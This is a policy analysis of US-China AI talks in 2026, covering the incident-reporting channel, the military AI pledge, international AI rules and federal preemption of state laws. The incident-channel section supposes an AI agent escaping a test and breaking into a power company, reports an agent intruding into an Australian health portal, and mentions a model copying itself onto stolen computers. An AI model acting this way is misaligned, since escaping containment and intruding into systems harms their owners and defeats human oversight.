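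A third possibility is that Xi wants better access to American AI chips. Americans who distrust talks with China often suspect it of using safety to bargain over technology. There is a precedent in the two countries' May 2024 talks on AI risks in Geneva, since China's account of them included a protest against American restrictions. Xi's recent remarks also fit. He told Trump in September that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths "rather than guarding against each other", and at the Shenzhen plenary, in the same week that Washington was tightening its chip limits, he asked for a "nondiscriminatory environment" for cooperation on innovation.

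The readout does not connect AI safety with chips, and China has little need to present a demand for chips as a concern about safety, because it objects to the chip restrictions openly. Xi could also be sincere about safety and still want the chips, just as American officials can worry about AI and still want their companies to win.

Xi's requests probably stem partly from real concern, since he expressed it to his own party before he raised it with Trump. It is harder to judge how large a part concern plays, because none of the requests has required China to give up much. The readout from Shenzhen contains no offer to let foreign experts test China's strongest models or to report accidents in its laboratories, either of which would be better evidence of concern than another speech.

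## What the United States and China agreed on AI

Trump and Xi discussed AI at all three of their meetings in 2026. In May they agreed that their governments should hold talks about it, and in September they agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. After the November meeting, Trump and his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described two more agreements, on joint "guardrails" and on military AI. China's written account of that meeting includes neither agreement. None of the three meetings seems to have produced a signed text on AI.

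### Beijing in May

Most of the evidence for the May agreement comes from China. On 19 May, four days after Trump's visit ended, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun answered a question at a daily briefing by saying that the two leaders had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and agreed to start a dialogue between their governments. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), which reported his remarks, gives no date or agenda for the talks.

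The White House had published its own fact sheet on the visit two days earlier. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative American think tank, listed the fact sheet's main announcements as a relationship of "strategic stability", shared positions on Iran and North Korea, and new boards for trade and investment, but did not include AI.

Observers disagreed about what the May talks had achieved. Stan (2026) pointed out in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the leaders had discussed guardrails but signed nothing. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, was more hopeful, writing that the meeting had moved AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for talks between the two countries. Specialists writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, published at Stanford, saw an "uncertain promise" in the new channels for dialogue.

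Officials did follow up, so "nothing" was a little harsh. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a Reuters report in July that the two governments were planning their first AI dialogue since Trump returned to office. Economic officials then met in New York shortly before Xi's visit to Washington and discussed warning each other of AI threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

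### Washington in September

Trump promised very little before the September summit. In a post on the morning of 24 September, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026), he wrote that super intelligence would be a big topic, but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is". He added that China held the same position. China's position differed somewhat, since Xi called for AI to stay under human control in his opening remarks that day.

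The summit nevertheless produced two agreements on AI. Late on 25 September, the White House announced in a fact sheet on the state visit a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a bilateral channel for AI incidents, with the next high-level exchange due by November (ChinaTechNews, *US, China agree on AI incident channel*, 2026).

China's account came out the next day in Xinhua's *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), which said the two sides had agreed to discuss the risks and benefits of AI, hold the next round of talks in November and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The Chinese business outlet Caixin, in *中美达成八点成果共识* ("China and the US reach an eight-point consensus", 2026), put the incident channel in its headline, ahead of the leaders' agreement on Iran.

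The two governments wrote separate accounts, which match closely except in what they call the technology. Neither had much reason to invent a commitment that the other could deny, so the September results are the best documented of the year. They are still only promises, and Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI. The three are at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit that works on crisis communication.

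The phrase "next round" suggests that both governments counted the New York meeting as the first. CBS News reported that they also agreed in Washington to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces. That work is separate from the AI channel.

On 28 September, a foreign reporter asked Guo whether China had made concessions. The reporter said China had long wanted a broad approach to AI, with ethical standards and human control, while the United States preferred to discuss only safety and warnings between particular parties. The reporter thought the new arrangement looked more like the American idea. In the exchange as reported in the Russian news agency Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* ("China's Foreign Ministry on the China-US AI dialogue", 2026), Guo did not say whether China's position was changing. He repeated that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing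 AI worldwide. In Xinhua's fuller version, he added that China would also keep talking to the United States.

The reporter had a point about the channel, but China had not abandoned its wider plans. It could talk to the United States about incidents while building its new AI organization in Shanghai. *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* ("Promoting the healthy and orderly development of global AI together", 2026), from the state-run site China Economic Net, expressed hope that the dialogue would eventually contribute to global AI rules.

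Bessent described the American agenda in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to the Reuters report that ChinaTechNews carried as *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that China's public summary listed neither subject. Both subjects may be on the agenda only because the United States wants them there.

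### How the incident channel would work

An incident channel lets one government quickly tell another that an AI system has done something dangerous, and that it was an accident. For example, if an AI agent built by an American company escaped from a test and broke into the computers of a Chinese electricity company, Chinese engineers would see an intrusion from American servers, and their government might conclude that the United States had attacked the power grid. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy warns that one country could mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation.

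In this example, a working channel would involve roughly five steps:

1. The American company notices that its agent has escaped and tells the US government.
2. American officials decide whether the incident is serious enough to report.
3. They send a warning over an agreed line, describing the system, what it has done so far and what it might do next.
4. Chinese officials check that the message is genuine, acknowledge it and alert the people who can protect the power company.
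5. The two sides keep exchanging information until someone has stopped the agent.

The governments have publicly settled very few of the details. According to Bessent, each would warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models, which would make governments rather than companies responsible for the warning. EconoTimes found no public statement of who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what either side should do after an alert.

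The second step may be the hardest to agree on. In June, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health portal. The known damage was small, and OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records. The two governments would have to decide whether Washington should tell Beijing about a case like this, in which the model was American but the victim was Australian. Reporting such cases might produce so many warnings that nobody reads them carefully, but if officials report only disasters, the warning could arrive too late to prevent one.

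In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarized by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche compared the channel with Cold War crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow. He argued that the United States and China do not yet share criteria for when to send a warning or an understanding of how to respond to one. Without these, a government could still mistake a technical failure for an attack.

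Much work remains, because AI incidents are harder to define than the nuclear incidents that Washington and Moscow agreed to report during the Cold War. The two governments set up their hotline in 1963 and signed an agreement in 1971 on when to use it. Each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and could lead to nuclear war. That was a fairly clear trigger, because a nuclear explosion is rare and hard to confuse with anything else. AI incidents range from a chatbot's bad advice to a model that copies itself onto stolen computers, and it is often unclear at first whether an AI system was responsible.

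Limiting reports to a country's "own" models also causes problems. Chinese companies release many of the best models that anyone can download and modify. If a criminal in a third country used one to attack an American hospital, the Chinese government might not know about it, and could reasonably say that it wasn't responsible for reporting the incident. Even when a model stays on its developer's servers, a government can report only what the developer has told it.

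A hotline also depends on the other government answering. In February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defense secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. The line worked, but China refused the call. A government may also be reluctant to send a warning, since it would be admitting a failure and might reveal what its most advanced systems can do.

The channel was apparently not yet running when Bessent spoke. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) still described it as a plan on 11 November, more than six weeks after the leaders agreed to it.

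### Shenzhen in November

The United States and China agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for what they call a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" and to carry out what their leaders had already agreed, according to the copy of China's readout that its internet regulator posted. The readout records no other joint decision about the future. The September agreements on AI presumably belong in the plan, but the readout does not list the plan's contents. It reports Xi's sentence about human control as his own view and does not mention guardrails or military AI.

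Trump described the meeting differently. He told NBC on the day of the summit that he and Xi thought it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Asked what "minimum" meant, he apparently said, "we didn't get into the definition."

BigGo Finance, a news aggregator, may not quote Trump exactly. Its article converts dollar amounts into yen, and its English quotations from his plenary speech match none of the other versions. The article probably relies on Japanese reports, so Trump's answers to NBC may have been translated into Japanese and back into English.

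He made a stronger claim at a White House press conference on 20 November. Sputnik's Chinese-language report quoted him as saying that he and Xi had agreed to draw up AI safety rules (安全规则) together. In *The AI arms race has a new front*, Catherine Thorbecke (2026) gives the English phrase as "joint guardrails" and notes that he offered no details. A translator could easily turn "guardrails" into "safety rules", which sounds more like law. Even in Sputnik's version, the two leaders had agreed to write rules but had not yet written any.

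Trump's two statements also differ. In the first he gave an opinion, that guardrails would be good, and in the second he described a commitment to write them. He may have exaggerated on the second day, when he also called the trip one of the most successful in American history. But China had a reason to leave an agreement out of the readout, because its diplomats tend to publish wording they have cleared in advance, and a remark the leaders made in conversation might not have qualified.

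### What Bessent said about military AI

Bessent told the television channel CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had also agreed on human involvement in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes him at length, and he described the agreement in three ways:

| Bessent's wording | What it would cover |
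|---|---|
| Humans "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" | Every decision, however small |
| SI not "autonomous for major military actions" | Major actions only |
| "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" | The launch of a major operation only |

These versions would have very different effects. Some warships carry guns that can detect and shoot down an incoming missile automatically, because a sailor would be too slow. If their software counts as SI, the first version would forbid the guns from operating automatically. The third would allow it, and would also allow an AI system to choose every target once a general had ordered the operation to begin. All three require only that a person be "involved", which could mean making the decision or just approving a list that a computer had written.

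The weakest version would change little. No country is known to want machines to start wars on their own. China called for human control of weapon systems in a 2021 position paper, and a 2023 Pentagon directive required that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. On 21 November, governments at the UN agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussing the subject.

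Bessent's account also lacks written support. Voice of America, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026), did not find the agreement in any written statement released after the talks. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, wrote on 28 November that neither side had explained how it would work. Bessent probably did not invent the agreement, since he went to Shenzhen with Trump and the idea resembles what Xi says in public. But any such promise would take effect through orders to the armed forces, and Bessent, who runs the Treasury, does not command them.

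The commitment on nuclear weapons that Biden and Xi made in Lima in 2024 is much better documented, because both governments included it in their published accounts of the meeting. The United States, Britain and France had already made a similar promise in 2022, so the new development was that China joined them. Nobody outside China can inspect its nuclear command system to verify compliance, and a statement by Biden does not legally bind Trump.

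The agreement Bessent described is broader than the one in Lima, because conventional war involves many more decisions than nuclear war and armies already use AI in some of them. It could therefore matter more, but for now it is weaker, since nobody could say with confidence whether a particular weapon broke it.

### How much the agreements reduce risk

Most analysts have welcomed the talks without expecting much from them. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), published after the September meeting, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a way to compete, which "makes it very difficult to take aggressive action together." According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said that cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information,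 but warned that distrust between the governments could hinder progress.

The two sides distrust each other. Asia Times (2026) reported in July that Chinese commentators thought Washington wanted AI talks because it feared losing the race, and that they expected more American restrictions whatever happened. *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026) reported that Bessent said in September that "nothing else would matter" if China won. A government that believes this will be slow to share anything that might help its rival.

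Bessent told CNBC that the race would not affect the agreement on military AI. That is plausible for decisions to launch major operations, which take hours or days to plan, but less so for air defense or cyberattacks, where the side that waits for human approval could lose.

Others defend the talks as preparation for a crisis. Kelly and colleagues argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before the first AI crisis, and analysts who spoke to CBS News valued the September summit mainly for its working groups, which could keep disputes from escalating. Bessent made a similar case for meetings between the leaders, saying in a speech that they had never met so often in one year, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). Frequent meetings help officials learn whom to call, but they also give each government regular opportunities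 to claim progress it has not made.

An incident channel could do a lot, at little expense, to keep one country from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it would do much less to prevent the accident itself. Exchanging testing methods seems more promising for prevention, because a laboratory that learns of a dangerous behavior from a foreign one can look for it in its own models. Nothing the two governments have announced would slow the race between their companies, which Kreps and others regard as the main obstacle to caution.

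The three meetings have probably reduced the total risk from AI only slightly, and most of that reduction depends on a channel that may not be operating yet. Few of the skeptics argue that the two countries would be safer without the channel.

### Guardrails and the speech

On the morning of 19 November, Trump promised not to allow anything that would "control or stifle SI". By his own account, he and Xi agreed that same day on the value of guardrails. Whether he contradicted himself depends on what he meant by "guardrails".

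In diplomacy between the United States and China, "guardrails" has often meant ways to stop rivalry from turning into conflict. A Carnegie Endowment (2026) study of Biden's China policy has a chapter called "The Struggle for Guardrails" that covers military contacts, climate talks and AI safety. Guardrails of this kind apply to governments rather than companies. The incident channel and the agreement on military AI both fit that description, so Trump could support them and still oppose all regulation of companies like OpenAI.

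If he meant rules about how companies build and release AI, the two statements are harder to reconcile. His defenders could answer that he was attacking "globalist" rules, whereas under a deal between two countries, foreign governments could not outvote the United States and no international body would enforce the terms. The deal would also bind China. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, but a limit that slowed both countries equally might not threaten that lead. The heads of American AI companies reason similarly. When Anthropic's Dario Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown in September, he warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead.

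The difference is real, but "globalist" describes it poorly. Under a joint rule, Chinese officials would help decide what American companies may do, and someone worried about foreign influence might dislike that more than a vague UN declaration. Each side would also want proof that the other was complying, which could require inspections far more intrusive than any the UN has proposed for AI. Other countries would have no say, even though the two governments would be setting terms for nearly all of the world's most capable models.

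Trump has probably not contradicted himself yet, because nothing he is known to have agreed with Xi restrains an American company. If the guardrails became actual rules, he would have to choose between them and his opposition to strict regulation. A ban on releasing models that fail a safety test, for example, would control SI by any ordinary meaning of the word, however many countries agreed to it. Calling the guardrails "minimum" and leaving them undefined let him put off that choice.

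### Since the summit

By early December neither government appeared to have published any text of the guardrails or the military AI agreement. It is also unclear whether the round of talks due in November took place. The governments had announced no separate date for it by 17 November. They may have counted the leaders' conversation as that round, since Bessent had said beforehand that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue.

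Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami. They will have to divide their attention there between AI, tariff cuts and a trade truce that expires in January.

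## How the United States treats international AI rules

In Shenzhen, Trump did not say which "globalist regulation" he meant. Most of what he could have meant consists of reports, conferences and declarations that do not bind companies. The main exception is European Union law, on which the United States has no vote.

*APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (Castillo and Kurtenbach, 2026), an Associated Press report from Shenzhen, also quotes the word "globalist", which supports the reading that Trump meant international rules.

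| Candidate | Legal force | What the Trump administration did |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | None | Let the founding resolution pass in 2025, then voted against appointing the members in 2026 |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | None | Called it an overreach |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | Binds countries that ratify it | Apparently has not sought ratification |
| Paris summit declaration, 2025 | None | Refused to sign |
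| New Delhi summit declaration, 2026 | None | Endorsed it |
| China's World AI Cooperation Organization | Unclear, probably slight | Has not joined |
| EU AI Act | Binds companies that operate in the EU | Lobbied against parts of it and threatened tariffs over European technology rules |

### The UN panel and dialogue

The UN General Assembly created the panel and the dialogue together in August 2025, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The panel has 40 experts, who write an annual report on what existing research shows about AI's opportunities and risks. The panel cannot inspect companies or make rules. The dialogue is an annual conference where governments, companies and researchers discuss policy.

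The United States did not force a vote on the resolution that set them up, though it could easily have done so. That same morning, its representative demanded a vote on an unrelated text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, and cast the only vote against it.

Six months later, in February, the Assembly had to appoint the panel's members, and this time the United States demanded a vote. Its representative called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She told the UN to focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than "attempt to regulate or stifle" new technologies. Trump repeated his diplomats' line in Shenzhen with nearly the same phrase, "control or stifle".

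The Assembly appointed the panel by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against. Another 72 of the 193 members cast no vote, so support was less widespread than the count suggests. But American allies supported the panel. The European Union welcomed it in a statement that Australia, Canada, Israel and South Korea joined. Ukraine also joined the statement, although it had abstained in the vote because it objected to one Russian expert with links to a state-owned bank.

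The American objection makes more sense as a worry about what the panel might lead to, since a yearly summary of research seems unlikely to stifle anything. The UN's climate panel, created in 1988, also began by summarizing research, and governments negotiated a climate treaty within four years. Some supporters want AI to follow the same path. In the February debate, Uruguay's representative, speaking for a large bloc of developing countries and China, asked for "comprehensive international frameworks". UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global governance mechanism when he opened the first dialogue in Geneva in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026).

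The dialogue itself gave little sign that such a treaty was close. More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 countries attended, but *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), by three legal scholars on EJIL: Talk!, found that the delegations shared few principles. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI rules grounded in human rights law, while Japan, Turkey and the developing countries' bloc did not mention human rights in their statements. The paper also found very little discussion of how to keep AI from threatening peace or security. Access to the technology was the recurring theme, and the paper considered it the most likely to produce commitments. The next dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027.

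American hostility to UN work on AI is recent. In March 2024, under Biden, the United States drafted the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which was nonbinding and called for "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems. More than 120 other countries backed it and it passed without a vote, according to eTrade for all's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*.

### The Council of Europe convention

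In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member countries that is separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature. The Biden administration signed on the first day. Canada and Japan, both APEC members, signed in early 2025.

A country that ratifies the treaty must make sure that its public authorities respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI. For example, someone whose rights an AI system has seriously affected should be able to find out enough about the decision to challenge it. For private companies, a country can either apply the treaty's principles directly or deal with the risks by other means, a choice American negotiators had pushed for. The treaty does not cover national defense, and countries need not apply it to their national security work. It has no court or fines, and its members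 report to one another at a conference.

The treaty would therefore require little of a company like OpenAI even if the United States ratified it. Trump does not seem to have asked the Senate to approve it or publicly withdrawn the American signature. A signature without ratification creates at most a duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose.

If Trump meant "globalist regulation" literally, this treaty is one of the best matches, since it is international, legally binding and about AI. He has shown much less interest in it than in the UN panel, whose work is not legally binding.

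### From Paris to Shenzhen

Vice President JD Vance set out the administration's position at the Paris AI summit on 11 February 2025. He said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety, and warned that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry as it was taking off. He complained that some governments were tightening the rules on American technology companies, and said America could not and would not accept it.

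But Vance did ask for "international regulatory regimes" that would foster AI rather than strangle it, and he said that concerns about safety would not disappear.

About 60 countries, including China and India, signed the Paris declaration, a non-binding call for open, inclusive, safe and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused to sign. Britain said the text did not deal clearly enough with global governance or national security, so the two countries probably had different reasons for refusing.

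Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, took a harder line in September 2025. He told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI. The administration was apparently still open to the UN using AI to enforce other kinds of rules. The day before Kratsios spoke, Trump had told the General Assembly that he wanted to use AI to check whether countries were obeying the treaty against biological weapons, and that he hoped the UN could help.

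Kratsios repeated his rejection of global governance at the New Delhi summit on 20 February 2026, eight days after the UN vote. The United States still endorsed the summit's declaration, as did China and more than 80 other countries and organizations. The declaration is entirely voluntary and focuses on spreading AI's benefits, especially to poorer countries. It also suited the US goal of selling American AI abroad, one of the main reasons Kratsios had gone to India.

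Almost everything Trump said about AI rules in Shenzhen repeated earlier statements by his administration. He had already called international control a "globalist scheme" at the UN in September. In Paris, Vance had conceded that AI carries risks and had said something close to Trump's promise not to "allow" foreign rules. The main change since Paris is that Trump opposed "any form" of globalist regulation, whereas Vance had distinguished between good and bad international rules for AI.

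### European law and American companies

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers an AI system or model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Developers of general-purpose models must document how their models work, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. Developers of the most capable models must also test for serious risks, reduce them, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

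The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can fine a model developer up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $50 billion in revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion.

An American company could escape the law by leaving Europe, but few want to give up so many customers. Training a separate model for each market would be very expensive, so companies generally sell Americans the same model they test for Europe. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this kind of influence the "Brussels effect". OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have signed the EU's voluntary code on how to comply, while Meta refused.

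In April 2025 the Trump administration's mission to the EU wrote to the Commission criticizing a draft of the code. That August, Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules discriminated against American technology companies. He did not single out the AI Act, and most of the dispute has been about taxes, online speech and competition law. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants. European companies and several EU governments had also asked for a delay, so American pressure was at most part of the reason.

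European law fits Trump's complaint better than any UN body does, because twenty-seven governments made it together and it controls what American companies may do. But no EU country belongs to APEC, so the summit was a poor place to warn Europe, if that was Trump's aim.

Some of the countries represented at the summit have their own AI laws. South Korea's took effect in January 2026 and requires large foreign companies to appoint a local representative, but the maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000. Vietnam has also passed one. Both are national laws, but an American company might find a dozen such laws harder to comply with than a single treaty.

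### What the APEC leaders adopted

The leaders adopted two relevant texts in Shenzhen on 19 November. APEC's website lists the main one, the *Shenzhen Outlook*, as the 2026 leaders' declaration. It reaffirms APEC's "voluntary, non-binding and consensus-building principles" (APEC, 2026). Xinhua's *APEC Statement on Harnessing Digital and Emerging Technologies for Employment and Prosperity* (2026) reported the adoption of the other, a statement on using technology to create jobs that is the closest thing to an AI annex. Because APEC works by consensus, the United States must have accepted both, on the same day that Trump promised not to allow anything that would control or stifle AI.

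Trump had little to object to in the *Outlook*, in which the leaders support "market-oriented and innovation-driven approaches" and the spread of new technology across the economy. They encourage members to address data breaches, online scams and the malicious use of technology, but do not suggest how.

The statement on jobs, also from APEC (2026), covers training, small businesses and the use of technology in schools and hospitals. One of its few firm commitments is the leaders' promise to protect workers' rights. It mentions safety once, in a phrase about "occupational safety and health".

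A year earlier in Gyeongju, the leaders had adopted an initiative specifically about AI, which runs from 2026 to 2030. It asked members to exchange policies, train workers, invest in data centers and voluntarily review how ready they are for AI. It acknowledged their "different approaches" to AI policy and took note of South Korea's plan for an AI center that it would pay for and run itself. Officials review progress every year. The word "risk" does not appear in the initiative, so the Shenzhen texts give slightly more attention to the dangers of new technology.

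The oddest difference is that the Shenzhen statement on jobs mentions AI by name only in the title of the Gyeongju initiative. Elsewhere the leaders write "digital and emerging technologies", more than a dozen times in a short text, even where it is awkward. Gyeongju's "foundational AI knowledge" became "foundational digital and emerging technologies knowledge", apparently because someone replaced the term in the earlier wording.

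Trump's order renaming AI may explain the phrase "digital and emerging technologies", which would have spared him and China an argument over what to call it. APEC's *Statement on Promoting AI Development in the Asia-Pacific Region*, from a forum in Chengdu on 24 July 2026, still used "AI" freely, and Trump's order came two months later. But the broader phrase also covers robots, electronic payments and much else, and China could have chosen that wider subject before the order.

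The Chengdu statement went slightly further on risk than anything the leaders adopted in November. Officials encouraged members "to consider policies that address risks and promote responsible AI adoption". A government could consider such a policy, reject it, and still comply. The American delegation could accept that text as easily as the others.

### Autonomous weapons in Geneva

Two days after Trump's speech, a UN arms conference in Geneva considered a proposal for international rules on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. According to a November 2026 report in The Science Diplomat, the United States proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement. Russia also resisted binding rules.

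The conference agreed on 21 November to start developing rules, and experts have two years to draft a text. Governments did not decide whether it will be legally binding.

The United States got part of what it wanted, since nobody has committed to a treaty. But the timetable is much shorter than the one it proposed, and a binding result remains possible. The conference decides by consensus, so an American objection could have blocked the agreement. Trump's government let a UN process for writing rules on military AI go ahead in the same week that Trump rejected "any form" of globalist regulation.

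His defenders could say that the two are compatible. Rules for weapons bind armies rather than companies, and some autonomous weapons use only simple sensors that few people would call AI. The United States can still block the experts' text in two years. It gave up very little by accepting the work now, while stopping it might have led the countries that want a treaty to negotiate one elsewhere, without an American veto, as supporters of bans on landmines and cluster munitions did.

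The American position on autonomous weapons had already hardened before Geneva, which looks like a modest concession by comparison. The United States supported General Assembly resolutions on these weapons in 2023 and 2024 but voted against one in 2025. At a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, the United States and China both declined to endorse a nonbinding declaration.

The administration seems comfortable with texts that promote the use of AI, and with forums where it has a veto, such as APEC and the Geneva conference. It objects most to permanent bodies that can continue despite its opposition, as the UN panel has. These factors fit its record better than the legal force of a text, which evidently does not decide whether the administration accepts it. It rejected nonbinding texts in Paris and Spain but accepted nonbinding texts in New Delhi and Shenzhen. This pattern rests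 on a handful of cases, and the officials involved may have had other reasons.

### The arguments for and against global rules

Critics of global rules often argue first that they take too long to write. The Geneva talks took 13 years to reach the drafting stage, and in that time AI went from recognizing pictures of cats to writing most of the code at some leading companies. Even the EU, which has courts and a parliament, struggled to keep up. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, about a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared, and lawmakers later had to add rules for general-purpose models to a bill that had hardly covered them.

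Governments can move faster when they agree on the problem. In 1987, two years after scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, countries signed a binding treaty to cut the chemicals responsible, with strong support from Ronald Reagan's administration. Only a few companies made most of those chemicals, and substitutes were being developed. The most capable AI models also come from a few companies, but AI would be harder to regulate this way because no available substitute would keep the benefits and remove the danger.

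A second worry is that rivals would control the rule-making body. The United States has one vote among 193 in the General Assembly, and many other members are authoritarian or buy their technology from China. Those members might form a majority and write rules that allow mass surveillance at home while restricting American exports. Supporters of the UN bodies reply that staying away makes this more likely. The UN panel started work despite the American vote against it. In the February debate, China's representative urged the panel to treat help for developing countries as a core issue, while the United States used its time to object to the panel's existence.

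The capture argument is strong against bodies that decide by majority, but much weaker against treaties, which the United States can refuse to sign, and forums where it can block the result. Someone who takes the argument seriously should prefer a small agreement among countries with advanced AI, each with a veto, to no agreement.

The administration also appeals to sovereignty. American voters cannot remove a UN official who writes a bad rule. But a country exercises its sovereignty when it joins a treaty, and it can usually leave later. The appeal to sovereignty also weakens the American case for threatening tariffs over European AI rules, because if each country should decide its own rules, the EU is entitled to decide which models companies may sell to Europeans. Trump could answer that European rules also affect the United States, which is true, but American sanctions and export controls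 affect foreign companies in much the same way.

Another argument for global rules is that AI developed in one country can cause harm in another. No Australian law, for example, could have made OpenAI test its agent properly in its American laboratory before the agent broke into the Australian health portal. Spain's representative told the General Assembly in February that AI creates an interdependence calling for governance "that no State can build by itself".

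Careful laws in the United States and China could protect much of the world without a global body, because most of the strongest models come from those two countries. This is a good argument for now, but it depends on both governments passing such laws and on no third country catching up. Other countries would also have to accept whatever risks those two governments tolerated.

Fear of a race to the bottom gives those two governments a reason not to act. If one country requires three months of safety testing before a company can release a powerful model, companies elsewhere can release theirs during those months and take some of the first company's customers. The first country then has a reason to shorten its tests, and its rivals have a reason to shorten theirs further. A common rule would remove the advantage of being less careful. The size of that advantage depends on how much regulation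 costs, which is disputed.

Critics reply that competition between countries can also lead to stricter rules, because companies often follow the rules of the strictest large market everywhere, as they do with some European rules. They add that separate national laws let governments learn from one another's mistakes, while a bad global rule would do harm everywhere and be hard to change. Both arguments have some force for rules about products on sale, but less for dangers that arise inside a laboratory before there is a product to sell, when the company has no foreign customers whose laws it must satisfy.

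The most difficult objection to a strict agreement is that cheating would be hard to detect. A government can count a rival's missiles from space, but it would find it much harder to learn whether a rival's laboratory had skipped a safety test. A country that kept the agreement could then fall behind one that only pretended to. Inspectors could monitor large data centers, which are hard to hide and use a lot of electricity, but they would need access that neither Washington nor Beijing has offered. The planned incident channel requires far less trust, because a country that received no warnings would be no worse off than it is today.

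## The campaign against US state AI laws

At home, Trump's main opponents on AI regulation are the states. In December 2025 he ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws in court, use funding to put pressure on the states, and draft a federal law that would override the state laws. A year later, Congress has not passed such a law, the agencies are behind schedule, and two of the best-known state laws are due to take effect within weeks.

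### Why an executive order cannot repeal a state law

Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, comes from Article VI of the US Constitution, which makes the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties "the supreme Law of the Land". A judge who finds that a state law conflicts with a valid federal statute must therefore apply the federal statute.

Congress sometimes writes preemption into a law. In 1978, for example, it barred states from regulating airlines' fares and routes. In other cases judges infer preemption, usually because a company cannot obey both laws at once or because the state law gets in the way of Congress's aims. Federal agencies can also preempt state law through rules, but only where Congress has given them the power to make those rules.

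Article VI of the Constitution does not list executive orders among the laws that override state law. A president can order the Justice Department to sue California, but the department must still show that California has violated a federal statute or the Constitution. Congress has passed no general law on AI, so state AI laws have few federal statutes to conflict with.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American privacy group, contends that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC is right about presidents but slightly too sweeping about agencies. Still, it is hard to find a statute in which Congress gave any agency general power over AI models.

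Courts have also long read the Constitution itself as forbidding states to favor their own businesses over those of other states or to burden trade between states too heavily. In his order, Trump relies partly on this rule and complains that some state laws reach beyond the state's borders. But in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the pork sold there comes from other states. If California can impose that rule on out-of-state farmers, it can probably require a safety report from an AI company based in California.

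AI companies may have a better chance with a First Amendment challenge. The amendment protects people from being forced to speak, and a court might treat a chatbot's answers, or some safety disclosures, as speech.

### The laws under attack

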